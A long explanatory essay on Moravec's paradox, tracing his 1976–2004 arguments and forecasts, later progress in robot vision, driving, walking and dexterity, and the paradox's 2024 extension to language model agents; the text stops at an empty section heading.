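# Moravec's paradox and language models: why knowledge came before persistence, and whether the gap will last

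## What Moravec claimed, 1976–1988

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess and logic, were easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as seeing and walking, were hard. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Stanford University in the 1970s and later at Carnegie Mellon University. His best-known statement of it is in *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about.

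Since late 2024, some writers have extended Moravec's paradox to language models, the systems behind current AI assistants. These models have more knowledge than any person, but for a long time they were bad at staying on task, recovering from mistakes and finishing long work. Whether the paradox applies to them depends on what Moravec claimed and why he thought it was true.

### The programs and the robots

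Moravec was generalizing from machines he knew firsthand. He recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that by 1965 computers were proving theorems in logic and geometry, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. Researchers then attached television cameras and mechanical arms to their computers so that the reasoning programs could collect information directly from the world. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely. Moravec rated this much worse than the performance of a six-month-old child. By 1991, two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

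Much of the difficulty lay in interpreting camera images. A computer receives a good picture as about a million numbers, each giving the brightness or color of one point, and none of them marks where a teacup ends and the table begins. Moravec explained in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that the builders of the first hand-eye programs used simpler scenes of bright cubes on a dark tabletop. Even then, the programs could locate and grab a block only sometimes, with luck, though they ran on more powerful computers than those that had already handled chess and calculus.

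Two mobile robots shaped Moravec's view more than robot arms did. One was Shakey, which was running by about 1970 at SRI, a research institute in California. Its creators cared mainly about logical problem solving and left seeing and steering mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates. Shakey's vision program took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a scene of clean walls and a few large, smooth solids.

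Its planner, STRIPS, was far better. STRIPS built plans from primitive actions, each with preconditions and consequences. The feat that most impressed Moravec was a plan to find a wedge, push it against a platform, drive up it and shove a block off the top, though the robot carried this out only in pieces. When something unexpected happened, STRIPS could replan incrementally, and in 1984 Moravec still called the system unmatched. So machines of 1970 were comparatively good at one kind of error recovery, in a world of a few objects.

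The other robot was the Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels that a mainframe computer steered by remote control. Moravec worked on it himself, and this project emphasized perception from the start. The Cart moved a meter at a time, and its program computed for about fifteen minutes before each move, so crossing a large room took about five hours, the life of a battery charge. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) reported several successful indoor courses of 20 meters, each with three or four swerves around obstacles, and an outdoor run in which the Cart avoided two obstacles and hit a third. The Cart's slowness was part of the problem outdoors, because the shadows moved during the run.

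A typical journey took about twenty moves, and it succeeded only if every move was accurate. Moravec discarded several promising methods because they were not reliable enough. A method that got each move right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about 36 percent of twenty-move journeys.

### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec gave two explanations of the pattern and did not always separate them. One is based on the age of human skills. In 1984 Moravec estimated that sensory and muscular control had been developing for a billion years, common-sense reasoning for about a million, and deep, high-level thinking for a few thousand. He called this last skill little more than a parlor trick that a few people learn against their natures. *Mind Children* gives a looser figure for abstract thought, perhaps under 100,000 years, but makes the same argument, that natural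 selection has had an immense time to improve the old skills and hardly any to improve the new ones. Human reasoning is therefore poor in absolute terms and easy for a machine to match, while human vision is extremely good and hard to match.

People misjudge how hard perception and movement are because nobody admires skills that every person and most animals share. Until recently, people also had no competitor to show them how badly they reason.

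Arithmetic was Moravec's favorite illustration. An average computer of 1984 could add a million large numbers in a second. Moravec estimated that one hundred-millionth of the neurons in a human brain, rewired as an efficient adding circuit, could do a thousand sums a second, and that a whole brain rewired this way would be 100,000 times faster than the computer. The brain therefore has more than enough neurons for fast arithmetic, but evolution organized them for other work.

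Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a psychological reason for the misjudgment in *Easy Things Are Hard* (1986), a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," he wrote. His examples went beyond perception and movement to include how people anticipate, plan and prevent trouble, which he thought must involve thousands and perhaps millions of little processes that pass for ordinary common sense.

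Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, blamed the field's idea of intelligence, which early researchers had equated with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging". In the 1980s he set out to build robots that sensed and acted without any reasoning. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

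### Computing power and the retina

Moravec's other explanation, which appeared earlier in his writing, concerns hardware. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he argued that AI was making disappointing progress because its computers were about a million times too weak. He compared the field to early aviation, writing that anything will fly with enough power. Flight is heartbreakingly difficult without enough power for the weight, he argued, and inventors who lack an engine spend their effort on refinements that would come more easily after a few bad airplanes had flown.

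To measure the shortage, Moravec needed a part of the nervous system whose job was already understood. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It performs simple operations across the whole image, such as picking out edges and motion, and programmers had written much the same operations for robots. Moravec could therefore estimate how long a computer took to do a retina's work and scale up from there.

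In 1976, Moravec estimated how much faster the human visual system was than a PDP-10, the mainframe used in AI laboratories. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated the image as a million points. The eye handles about ten images a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation. If it computes as densely as the retina, the visual system carries out 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 operations on million-point images every second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so by this estimate the visual system was 1.6 million times as fast. Moravec reduced the figure to about 100,000, reasoning that a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

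He checked this with a cruder calculation for the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, and compared the total with the most a PDP-10's circuits could do. The brain's total was about a million times larger.

Moravec repeated the retina argument in 1984 and again found vision programs 100,000 times too slow, and computers a million times too weak for the whole brain. But he mistakenly converted 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour instead of 36 million, so his own inputs imply gaps roughly ten times wider. The error matters less than its size suggests, because Moravec assumed that computing power per dollar grew a thousandfold each decade, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes a little over three years.

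For *Mind Children* he did the estimate again and expressed it in operations per second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, later set out the retina's share step by step. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. The retina does this at a million points, ten times a second:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

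The Cray 2, one of the leading supercomputers of the late 1980s, ran at roughly a billion operations a second. Robotics researchers had computers that ran at about a million.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain. In 1988 he scaled up by the number of neurons and got ten trillion operations a second. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that for a later book he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. For both figures, Moravec openly assumed that the rest of the brain computes about as intensively as the retina, the one small part anyone understood.

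By 1991 Moravec was expressing the paradox as ratios. He estimated that average computers were a million times more powerful than people in arithmetic and about equal to them in narrow areas of rational thought, such as chess or theorem proving. In perception, movement and common sense, he estimated that computers were a million times less capable.

### A claim about order

For Moravec, the two explanations fit together. Evolution built a great deal of efficient computation into the old skills, and the amount of that computation determines how much computing power a machine needs to match them. He joined the explanations explicitly in a published exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). He wrote that the early AI researchers had made a giant mistake in thinking they could get full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that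 most of what makes people smart is unconscious, and that it needs trillions of operations a second as well as an enormous store of knowledge.

Separately, though, the explanations support different expectations. If seeing is hard for machines because evolution's design is intricate and hidden from introspection, we can't infer from that alone when it will become easier, or whether it will. If it is hard because computers are too slow, we can use the price of computers to work out a date.

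In 1976 Moravec observed that the price of an electronic function had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall faster as microprocessors spread, and concluded that the gap could close in about ten years. His later predictions allowed more time. *Mind Children* opens with the belief that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", a line that Kirkus Reviews quoted when the book came out.

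The phrase "difficult or impossible" in Moravec's famous sentence describes the machines of 1988. He expected machines to gain the harder abilities eventually. In 1984 he thought that robot builders working up from perception and reasoning researchers working down from logic would most likely meet in the middle. His original claim was about which abilities machines acquire first, and it set no limit on what they could eventually acquire.

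John McCarthy, another founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, disputed the hardware explanation within weeks of the 1976 essay. He wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) that there was no guarantee the ideas of the day would produce human-level vision or intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. McCarthy thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and he used to joke that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. He also thought that existing computers might already be enough if someone programmed them well.

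An estimate of the brain's speed can't settle that dispute, because it gives only the hardware that would suffice for a program nobody had yet written. Moravec's essay already contained two replies. The first was that faster machines would let researchers try rival schemes that had been too slow to run, and the results would suggest improvements. The second was that evolution had produced intelligent animals at least twice, among the vertebrates and among the octopuses and squid, whose last common ancestor with us was something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerves. If blind trial and error had succeeded more than once, he reasoned, intelligence could not be very hard to build. This argument supports confidence that some route exists, but it is much weaker evidence that computing power was the only thing missing.

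### Language models, agents and persistence

Language models, which revived interest in the paradox, are a different kind of machine from the game players and robots Moravec wrote about. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from numbers adjusted during training. Developers train it first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or opening a file, receives the result, and acts again.

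One way to apply the paradox to language models is to compare them with robots. For example, *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), a list of interview questions drafted partly by language models, notes that the models write, code and reason well but remain physically incompetent. The newer application contrasts a model's knowledge with its persistence and does not involve robots.

Persistence here means keeping to a goal over many steps. It includes tracking progress, recovering from errors and not stopping early, and a person can have one of these without the others. Moravec's 1991 essay contains an example, though he used it to make a point about arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand and had 707 digits by 1873, but because of a mistake he never caught, every digit after the 527th was wrong. Shanks did not stop early, but he lacked error recovery,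 which means noticing an earlier mistake and repairing it before it ruins the result.

Moravec did not describe persistence as a skill that machines would find hard, though one of his examples involves it. In *Robots That Rove* he imagined sending a robot down a hall to the third door to fetch a cup. Posters and poor lighting hide the second door from its cameras, so it miscounts and goes through the fourth door, which opens onto a stairwell. A safety routine then takes control and backs it away from the drop. An onlooker might conclude that the robot took fright and forgot its errand, and Moravec thought it would be right to describe it that way. In today's terms, the robot lost track of its progress and then dropped its goal, but the cause was a failure of vision, which was the problem Moravec wanted to fix.

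*Mind Children* describes the same errand with the opposite fault. In the passage, reproduced in readers' notes on biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children* page, the robot finds the door closed, cannot open it, and keeps knocking until somebody comes. Moravec compared it to a wasp that will apparently keep reopening its burrow for as long as an experimenter keeps moving the caterpillar it has brought. He proposed a module that detects repetition and generates a weak pain signal each time, which would gradually stop the knocking and make the robot capable of boredom. One of the readers, Amol Mali, pointed out in 1995 that a robot sent to wake someone asleep inside should keep knocking.

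## What became of perception, movement and reasoning, 1988–2026

Robots started to improve about two years after *Mind Children* came out. For three decades before that, robotics researchers had used computers that ran at about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Computing became much cheaper in that time, but laboratories spent the savings on more machines rather than faster ones, moving from one shared mainframe to a workstation on every desk. After 1990 the price of a machine leveled off and its speed began to double every year. By 2000 a good desktop computer ran at 1,000 MIPS.

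*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) compares two maps that Moravec's programs made, each from about 20 sets of camera images. In 1980 the Stanford Cart's mainframe could locate only a few dozen corners of objects, and the Cart blundered every few tens of meters. In 2000 a 1,000-MIPS Macintosh took about 100,000 distance measurements from its images and produced a three-dimensional map that looked like a fuzzy photograph. This is good evidence for Moravec's view that weak computers had held robots back, but better software also contributed. The Macintosh was a thousand times faster than the mainframe, and programming tricks he found in 1992 cut the computation needed for such maps by a factor of a hundred.

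### Recognizing objects

Seeing involves recognizing objects as well as finding surfaces and open space. In 1966 Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, assigned students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer. The goal was to name the objects in a scene. For more than forty years afterward, researchers wrote explicit procedures for finding lines, shapes and shading, but their programs remained bad at naming what was in ordinary photographs.

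Image recognition improved sharply in 2012, in an annual contest that used ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs. Contestants trained their programs on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and each program then had five guesses at the label of each new picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time. The next best entry missed it 26.2 percent of the time, and the winners in 2010 and 2011 had missed it 28.2 and 25.8 percent of the time. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was 3.6 percent, compared with about 5 percent for a person who had practiced on the categories.

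The network's design descended from one that Kunihiko Fukushima had described in 1979. Networks of this kind detect small local patterns and apply the same detectors everywhere in the image, so they can recognize a cat in the lower left corner as well as one in the middle. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun trained such networks to read handwritten digits using backpropagation, a method that works backward from an error to find how much to adjust each connection. LeCun didn't have millions of labeled photographs or a computer powerful enough to train a network on them. ImageNet's creators later gathered the photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them, and the Toronto group trained its network in five or six days on two graphics cards sold for video games.

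Moravec's hardware explanation fits this case. Together, the two cards could do about three trillion operations a second, about three million times as many as the computers he had complained about in the 1980s. He had also foreseen the division of labor between training and use. In his 1998 paper on brain-scale hardware, he expected big computers at the factory to process large training sets, and manufacturers to copy the results into many robots with weaker computers.

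As Moravec said, evolution's design was intricate and introspection couldn't reveal it, but physiologists with electrodes could reveal some of it, and a small part was enough to begin building machine vision. Fukushima based his design on the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay Brooks published in September 2025, argues that the famous image-labeling programs never learned to see from nothing, because their builders had copied some of this anatomy into the network before training began.

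Robot builders can now buy much of what Moravec spent decades on. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025) lists real-time detection of people and trainable image labeling among the available parts, and describes robot mapping as mature. But *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) still lists visual understanding as an open problem. ImageNet measured whether a system could name an object, but a robot in a crowded kitchen also has to pick out the right object, see where to grasp it, and judge where it can step safely without knocking something over.

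### Driving

In July 1995, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle called Navlab 5 crossed the United States to San Diego with a 25-MIPS laptop steering and researchers on board working the throttle and brakes. According to Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (1999), the laptop steered more than 95 percent of the time. Five percent of a trip that long is well over a hundred miles.

Moravec knew that such a demonstration was far from a product. Customers routinely rejected transport and security robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves into a corner or fell down the stairs. He wrote that a robot could be forgiven a failure after six months of work. The best experimental robots of the mid-1990s could navigate office hallways for days before getting lost.

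Driverless vehicles improved quickly over three races organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile desert course, and the best got a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007, six completed a course through a mock town with other traffic. Removing the driver from a public service took another 13 years. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project that had hired several of the racers, opened fully driverless taxis to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020.

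Within its service areas, Waymo's system is now safer than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the company, compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with the record of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. But Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding its taxi business.

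Self-driving cars also do somewhat less than people had in mind. Brooks points out that in 2018 the term meant a car that needed no human input once it had a destination. By 2025 it covered cars with nobody in the driver's seat, but people monitored them remotely and occasionally sent instructions. So cars can now drive themselves in mapped cities with human help on call, about 25 years after a laptop could do most of the steering.

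### Walking

Engineers at Waseda University built a full-size walking humanoid in the early 1970s, and Honda unveiled its ASIMO in 2000. Most walking humanoids of this period balanced by a rule that two Serbian engineers introduced in about 1969. Sensors in the soles measure the forces from the ground, and the controller keeps their balance point inside the robot's footprint so that the robot doesn't tip. The rule works well on floors the engineers have planned for. At DARPA's 2015 contest for disaster-response robots, humanoids fell over while opening doors and stepping out of vehicles, and the winner could kneel and roll on wheels.

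Engineers then turned to training walking controllers in simulation. A simulated robot repeatedly tries to walk and falls over, and training strengthens whatever kept it upright for longer. Engineers then copy the finished controller into a real robot. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that most modern humanoids now walk with learned controllers. He said the sudden improvement came a couple of years earlier and was partly due to much better hardware.

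RoboCup, an annual soccer tournament for robots, gives a rough measure of the change. Moravec (2003) recalled in *Robots, After All* that finding the ball and pushing it was a major accomplishment at the first tournament, in 1997. The players then were small, and a computer controlled them using an overhead camera. In 2026, 55 teams entered humanoids, and two sides of eleven played a demonstration match. The organizers also play against the robots every year. Biswas said the game used to be trivial for the humans and is getting less easy, though he wouldn't yet call it hard.

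Engineers have largely solved the problem of controlling a humanoid robot's walk, but the robots aren't yet safe enough for a home. People's legs are springy, with tendons that store energy and return it at the next step. Current humanoids are stiff, and they recover from a stumble by pumping a lot of energy into their motors. If the robot falls anyway, that energy goes into flailing metal limbs. Brooks estimates that a robot twice the size of today's small, fairly safe models would need eight times the energy, because its mass grows with the cube of its length. In a fall, it would land with sixteen times the energy, because its body would also drop twice as far. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size humanoid while it walks, and he doesn't expect regulators to certify such machines for shared spaces until somebody designs a safer kind.

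### Hands

In Google's 2025 article *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, restated Moravec's paradox as it applies to hands: "What comes naturally to humans is difficult for robots."

In 1961, Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, built a computer-controlled hand that could pick up and stack blocks. The most common robot hand today is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. The usual alternative is a suction cup. Some of the progress in warehouses came from adapting the objects, since soft shipping packages and suction cups have developed together to suit each other. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

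Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope to get around these difficulties by training humanoids largely on videos of people using their hands, much as other developers trained networks on speech, photographs and text. Brooks thinks this will fail because each of the earlier successes relied on a technology that already captured the parts of a signal that people need. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener must hear. Cameras record a scene so that someone elsewhere can understand it, and writing does the same for language. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, transmit it and play it back, so the videos leave out much of the information a skilled hand uses.

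A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles repeatedly, drops matches, and takes about four times as long.

But she does light it. She had also learned the skill with full sensation, and she kept the feeling in the rest of her hand and the sense of force in her muscles. The videos are good evidence that human hands rely heavily on touch, but weaker evidence of how much touch a robot would need. One reader of the essay brought up a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that factory work and nursing demand very different dexterity from hers, and that nobody without touch could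 reach into a bag and find the right object by feel.

Another reader raised a harder objection. Language models mastered language from text alone, which skeptics had long held impossible because words refer to things the machine has never encountered. Brooks concedes in the essay that this astonished him and most other researchers. The same reader gave part of the answer, which is that an enormous amount of text already existed and nothing similar exists for hands. Brooks had made the point a few months earlier in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, writing that robot companies have to pay people to perform tasks while equipment records them. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, calls this shortage the robot data gap, and in the podcast episode *Ken Goldberg* (2025) he discussed why humanoids for personal use may be decades away. The shortage of data is the firmer part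 of Brooks's case, because it would slow progress in robotics even if robots needed much less touch than people do.

Brooks also predicted in September 2025 that the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind brought out Gemini Robotics 2, which directs a humanoid's whole body, including the legs and fingers. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most delicate work. Google DeepMind's figures, which Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collected, vary a great deal by task:

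| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb, multi-fingered hand | 92% |
| Picking objects from a shelf, humanoid | 76.3% |
| General picking and placing, two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |
| Picking objects from the floor, humanoid | 45.7% |
| Tying a trash bag, multi-fingered hand | 44% |
| Closing a ziplock bag, multi-fingered hand | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb, multi-fingered hand | 36% |
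| Using a dustpan, multi-fingered hand | 32% |

Removing a bulb is much easier than fitting one, presumably because fitting it means lining up the thread first.

Even the best of these results means two failures in every 25 attempts, a rate Moravec's old customers would not have accepted. According to Humanoid Guide, Google DeepMind still describes dexterous work with several fingers as challenging.

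Newman suggests judging any robot demonstration by asking which difficulties it leaves out. Some robot hands now have 27 independent movements, slightly more than a human hand, and some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip. But no hand combines flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability at a human level, and the tiny sensors don't survive heavy use. A general worker also has to plan the job, replan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen, and know where a particular household keeps its supplies. Google DeepMind's tests require fairly little of this, since each task is a short job that somebody has already picked out for the robot.

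Planning may be the easiest item on Newman's list to make progress on, because language models can help with it. Newman credits systems such as ChatGPT and Claude with rapid progress in planning, judgment and common sense, but expects the physical world to add difficulties. Better planning also won't make a robot's fingers more durable. None of these results contradicts Brooks's prediction, which was about profitable deployment.

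### Moravec's dated forecasts

Moravec's forecasts of computing power were excellent, except for the first, a ten-year forecast made in 1976. It failed, and he later explained that he had been assuming an effort on the scale of the Apollo program. In *Mind Children* (1988), he used his estimate for a whole brain, which was then ten trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 2004 he noted that Virginia Tech had already passed it by linking 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million. A $700 graphics card passed it in 2017. Gwern calls the 1988 forecast remarkably accurate, though if anything it was more than a decade too cautious.

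By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain to 100 trillion operations a second, or 100 million MIPS, and he expected $1,000 machines to reach it in the 2020s. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* he gave the date as about 2025. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card that does roughly 105 trillion calculations a second, at a list price of $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. The card still needs a computer around it, and it reaches that speed only on work that splits into many parallel pieces, but the forecast was close. The claim that 100 trillion operations a second match a brain still rests on his extrapolation from the retina.

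Moravec expected four generations of "universal robots", machines that owners could program for many jobs, as they program a computer. He named each generation after the animal whose abilities it would roughly match. The earlier dates in the table are those he gave in NOVA's *Hans Moravec* in 1997, and he repeated the first and last of them in 1999. The later dates come from his 2003 article.

| Generation | What it would do | Power needed, 1999 estimate | Date given 1997–1999 | Date given 2003 |
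|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Almost any simple chore, inflexibly | 5,000 MIPS | 2010 | 2020 |
| Mouse | Learn from reward and punishment | 100,000 MIPS | about 2020 | about 2033 |
| Monkey | Rehearse tasks in a mental simulation | 5 million MIPS | about 2030 | about 2043 |
| Human | Abstract and reason about the world | 100 million MIPS | about 2040 | by about 2053 |

Moravec's lizard-level robot, which in 1999 was meant to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, had not arrived by either of its predicted dates, 2010 and 2020. By 2010 robots vacuumed many homes, and some models had begun to map the rooms as he had predicted, but they couldn't dust a shelf or carry out the trash. Computing power can't have been the obstacle, at least by Moravec's own conversion, because ordinary desktop processors were far past the lizard's 5,000 MIPS by 2010. Brooks noted in 2025 that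 three-dollar chips for controlling motors were more powerful than the main processors of robots from 15 years earlier.

In *Robots*, an undated talk, Moravec added a frog-like stage at 2015 and put the lizard at 2020 and larger mammals at 2030. His date for the human generation also kept moving later. In 1998 the interviewer Carlo Bertocchini complained that *Mind Children* had put human-level robots forty years away and that Moravec was still saying forty years a decade later. Moravec replied that the date for the hardware had come closer, and that younger developers might finish in under thirty years. In 2003 his estimate was fifty years.

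The abilities Moravec assigned to each generation of robots also didn't arrive in order. He reserved rehearsal in simulation for the monkey generation, but engineers now use it to teach robots to walk, which lizards can already do. The abstract reasoning he reserved for the human generation arrived in language models, which have no bodies. A language model can suggest why a host might put candles on the table, one of Moravec's examples of what a monkey-level robot would explain, but robots that could reliably fetch the candles are still in development. It's too early to judge his predictions for 2030 and 2040, but if a humanlike robot appears by 2040, it won't have followed the sequence he described.

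In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that he would be proved wrong if computers became powerful enough to match a whole brain and robots still lacked some animal or human skill. Researchers would then have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack. Dexterity is now a candidate for such a skill, because computers are powerful enough and robots still lack it. But the test works only if robots are missing nothing else. Moravec wrote in the same article that arms and other mechanisms adequate for manual work already existed, and that only the artificial brain was missing. Newman and Brooks both disagree when it comes to hands. Until someone builds a sturdy hand with good touch and gathers enough data to train it, we can learn little about the limits of computers from robots' failure to match human fingers.

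### The supposedly easy half

The programs that had made reasoning look easy for computers worked in closed domains, where the programmer had specified every object and legal move in advance. In 2000 Moravec wrote that the first of them "merely matched single human beginners in razor-narrow tasks". He explained the limitation using the example of a medical diagnosis program, whose symbols mean nothing until a doctor has examined the patient, typed in the symptoms and carried out the recommended treatment.

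Chess, the usual example of a skill that is easy for computers, also took a lot of computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that examined moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS computer would. Two years earlier, Navlab 5 had steered across the country on 25 MIPS, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. The comparison is unfair to Deep Blue, which had to beat the best player in the world, while Navlab's steering would have failed an ordinary driving test. But it shows how much the paradox depends on the standard chosen for each skill. For example, playing decent chess and moving about like a one-year-old fall short of the best human performance by very different amounts.

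Outside closed domains, reasoning was as hard to automate as vision. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc, whose staff spent decades entering everyday knowledge by hand. It never produced a program with general common sense. In 2011 Hector Levesque, a researcher at the University of Toronto, proposed a test of ambiguous pronouns. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, which of them is too big? People answer without noticing the ambiguity, but grammar doesn't resolve it, so a program needs to know something about trophies and suitcases. In a 2016 contest using such questions, the best program got 58 percent right. By 2019 language models were scoring about 90 percent on Levesque's original set.

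Over the next few years language models went from solving such puzzles to answering open-ended questions on almost any subject. Brooks writes that nobody had expected this so soon, and that the models did it without the experience of the world that researchers had thought essential. Moravec was one of those researchers, and expected a reasoning program to need the monkey generation's simulator underneath it to connect its symbols with physical things. In 1997 he had also predicted that robots would match people last at dealing with the physical world and at social interaction. He was right about the physical world, but machines could hold a conversation, which is a large part of social life, well before robots had competent hands.

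The models' reasoning still has gaps. Brooks complained in 2025 that they were prone to "rabid confabulations", or false statements made with confidence. By September 2026 Newman thought that when AI failed at office work, it was often because nobody had given it enough context.

Machines learned to name objects in photographs several years before they could say why a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase. This contradicts the popular version of Moravec's paradox, in which thinking is easy for machines and everything else is hard. It is consistent with Moravec's own version, because in 1991 he counted common sense among the hard problems, along with perception and movement, as Minsky had in 1986.

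### How long the difficulties lasted

Programs proved theorems and played respectable checkers within about a decade of the first attempts. Driving took roughly 35 years, from the first road-following vehicles of the mid-1980s to driverless taxis. Object recognition and walking each took about 50 years.

The time taken by the final stretch varied even more. Object recognition went from getting a quarter of the labels wrong to beating a practiced person in about four years, while self-driving cars took a quarter of a century to go from mostly steering themselves to carrying passengers without a driver. A driving mistake can kill someone, and it takes millions of miles to record the rare situations that cause such mistakes. Object recognition could use photographs that were already on the web, and a wrong label in a contest harmed no one.

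Manipulation has remained difficult for longer than any of these problems. In July 2026, sixty-five years after Ernst's machine stacked blocks, one of the most capable robots still failed in about two out of three attempts to screw in a light bulb.

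## How the paradox was applied to language model agents, 2024–2025

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of new mathematics problems that take skilled mathematicians hours or days. The best language models of the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, responded that the models also failed at much easier tasks. The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence* reports that he saw this as a new aspect of Moravec's paradox. The models were approaching expert level, he wrote, yet "you wouldn't hire them over a person for the most menial jobs". In his view, they could solve hard, closed problems that were neatly described to them, but they struggled to "coherently string together long, autonomous, problem-solving sequences" that a person would find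 very easy.

In late December, Ege Erdil (2024), then a researcher at Epoch AI, made a fuller argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. He thought Moravec's evolutionary explanation was partly right but incomplete, and tried to repair it. Basic communication, for example, is a very old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do, so the age of a skill can't be all that matters.

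### What a genome can hold

Erdil started from how much information natural selection can pass on. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each one corresponds to an adjustable number in an artificial network, stored in one byte, a full record of these numbers would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes (Erdil gives 400). On either figure, it is more than a hundred thousand times too small to hold that record. Humans also share a good part of their genome with plants, which have no brains.

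Genes therefore can't contain the settings of an adult brain. They can specify its general layout, the rules by which it learns and some basic instincts. Experience has to supply the rest. So evolution is more like a long search for a good network design and a good way to train it than like training a neural network.

Erdil then asked how good the resulting design is. He put the brain's speed at between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second; the lower figure is Moravec's from 1998. A person lives roughly a billion seconds by age 30, so growing up takes between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 had already used at least about as much computation, and far more data than any person takes in. If their learning methods had been as good as the brain's, they would have been better than people at everything. They weren't better at everything, so the brain must learn some things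 much more efficiently.

Erdil proposed two conditions for identifying the skills that natural selection has refined. First, the skill must be old, because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which bacteria need to survive exposure to the drug, can take hundreds of generations to spread through a laboratory population. Second, being better at the skill must have helped animals leave more descendants. Communication fails the second condition because an animal gains little from being eloquent if others can't understand it. Abstract reasoning is too recent to meet the first, but seeing and moving meet both.

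Erdil pointed out a gap in this argument, which is that a billion years of selection helps only if there were better designs left to find. He took the weak performance of AI systems on some tasks as evidence that there were, though not decisive evidence. This is close to circular, because that weak performance is also what the argument is supposed to explain. The argument needs evidence of evolutionary tuning that doesn't depend on how well machines perform.

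### Differences between people

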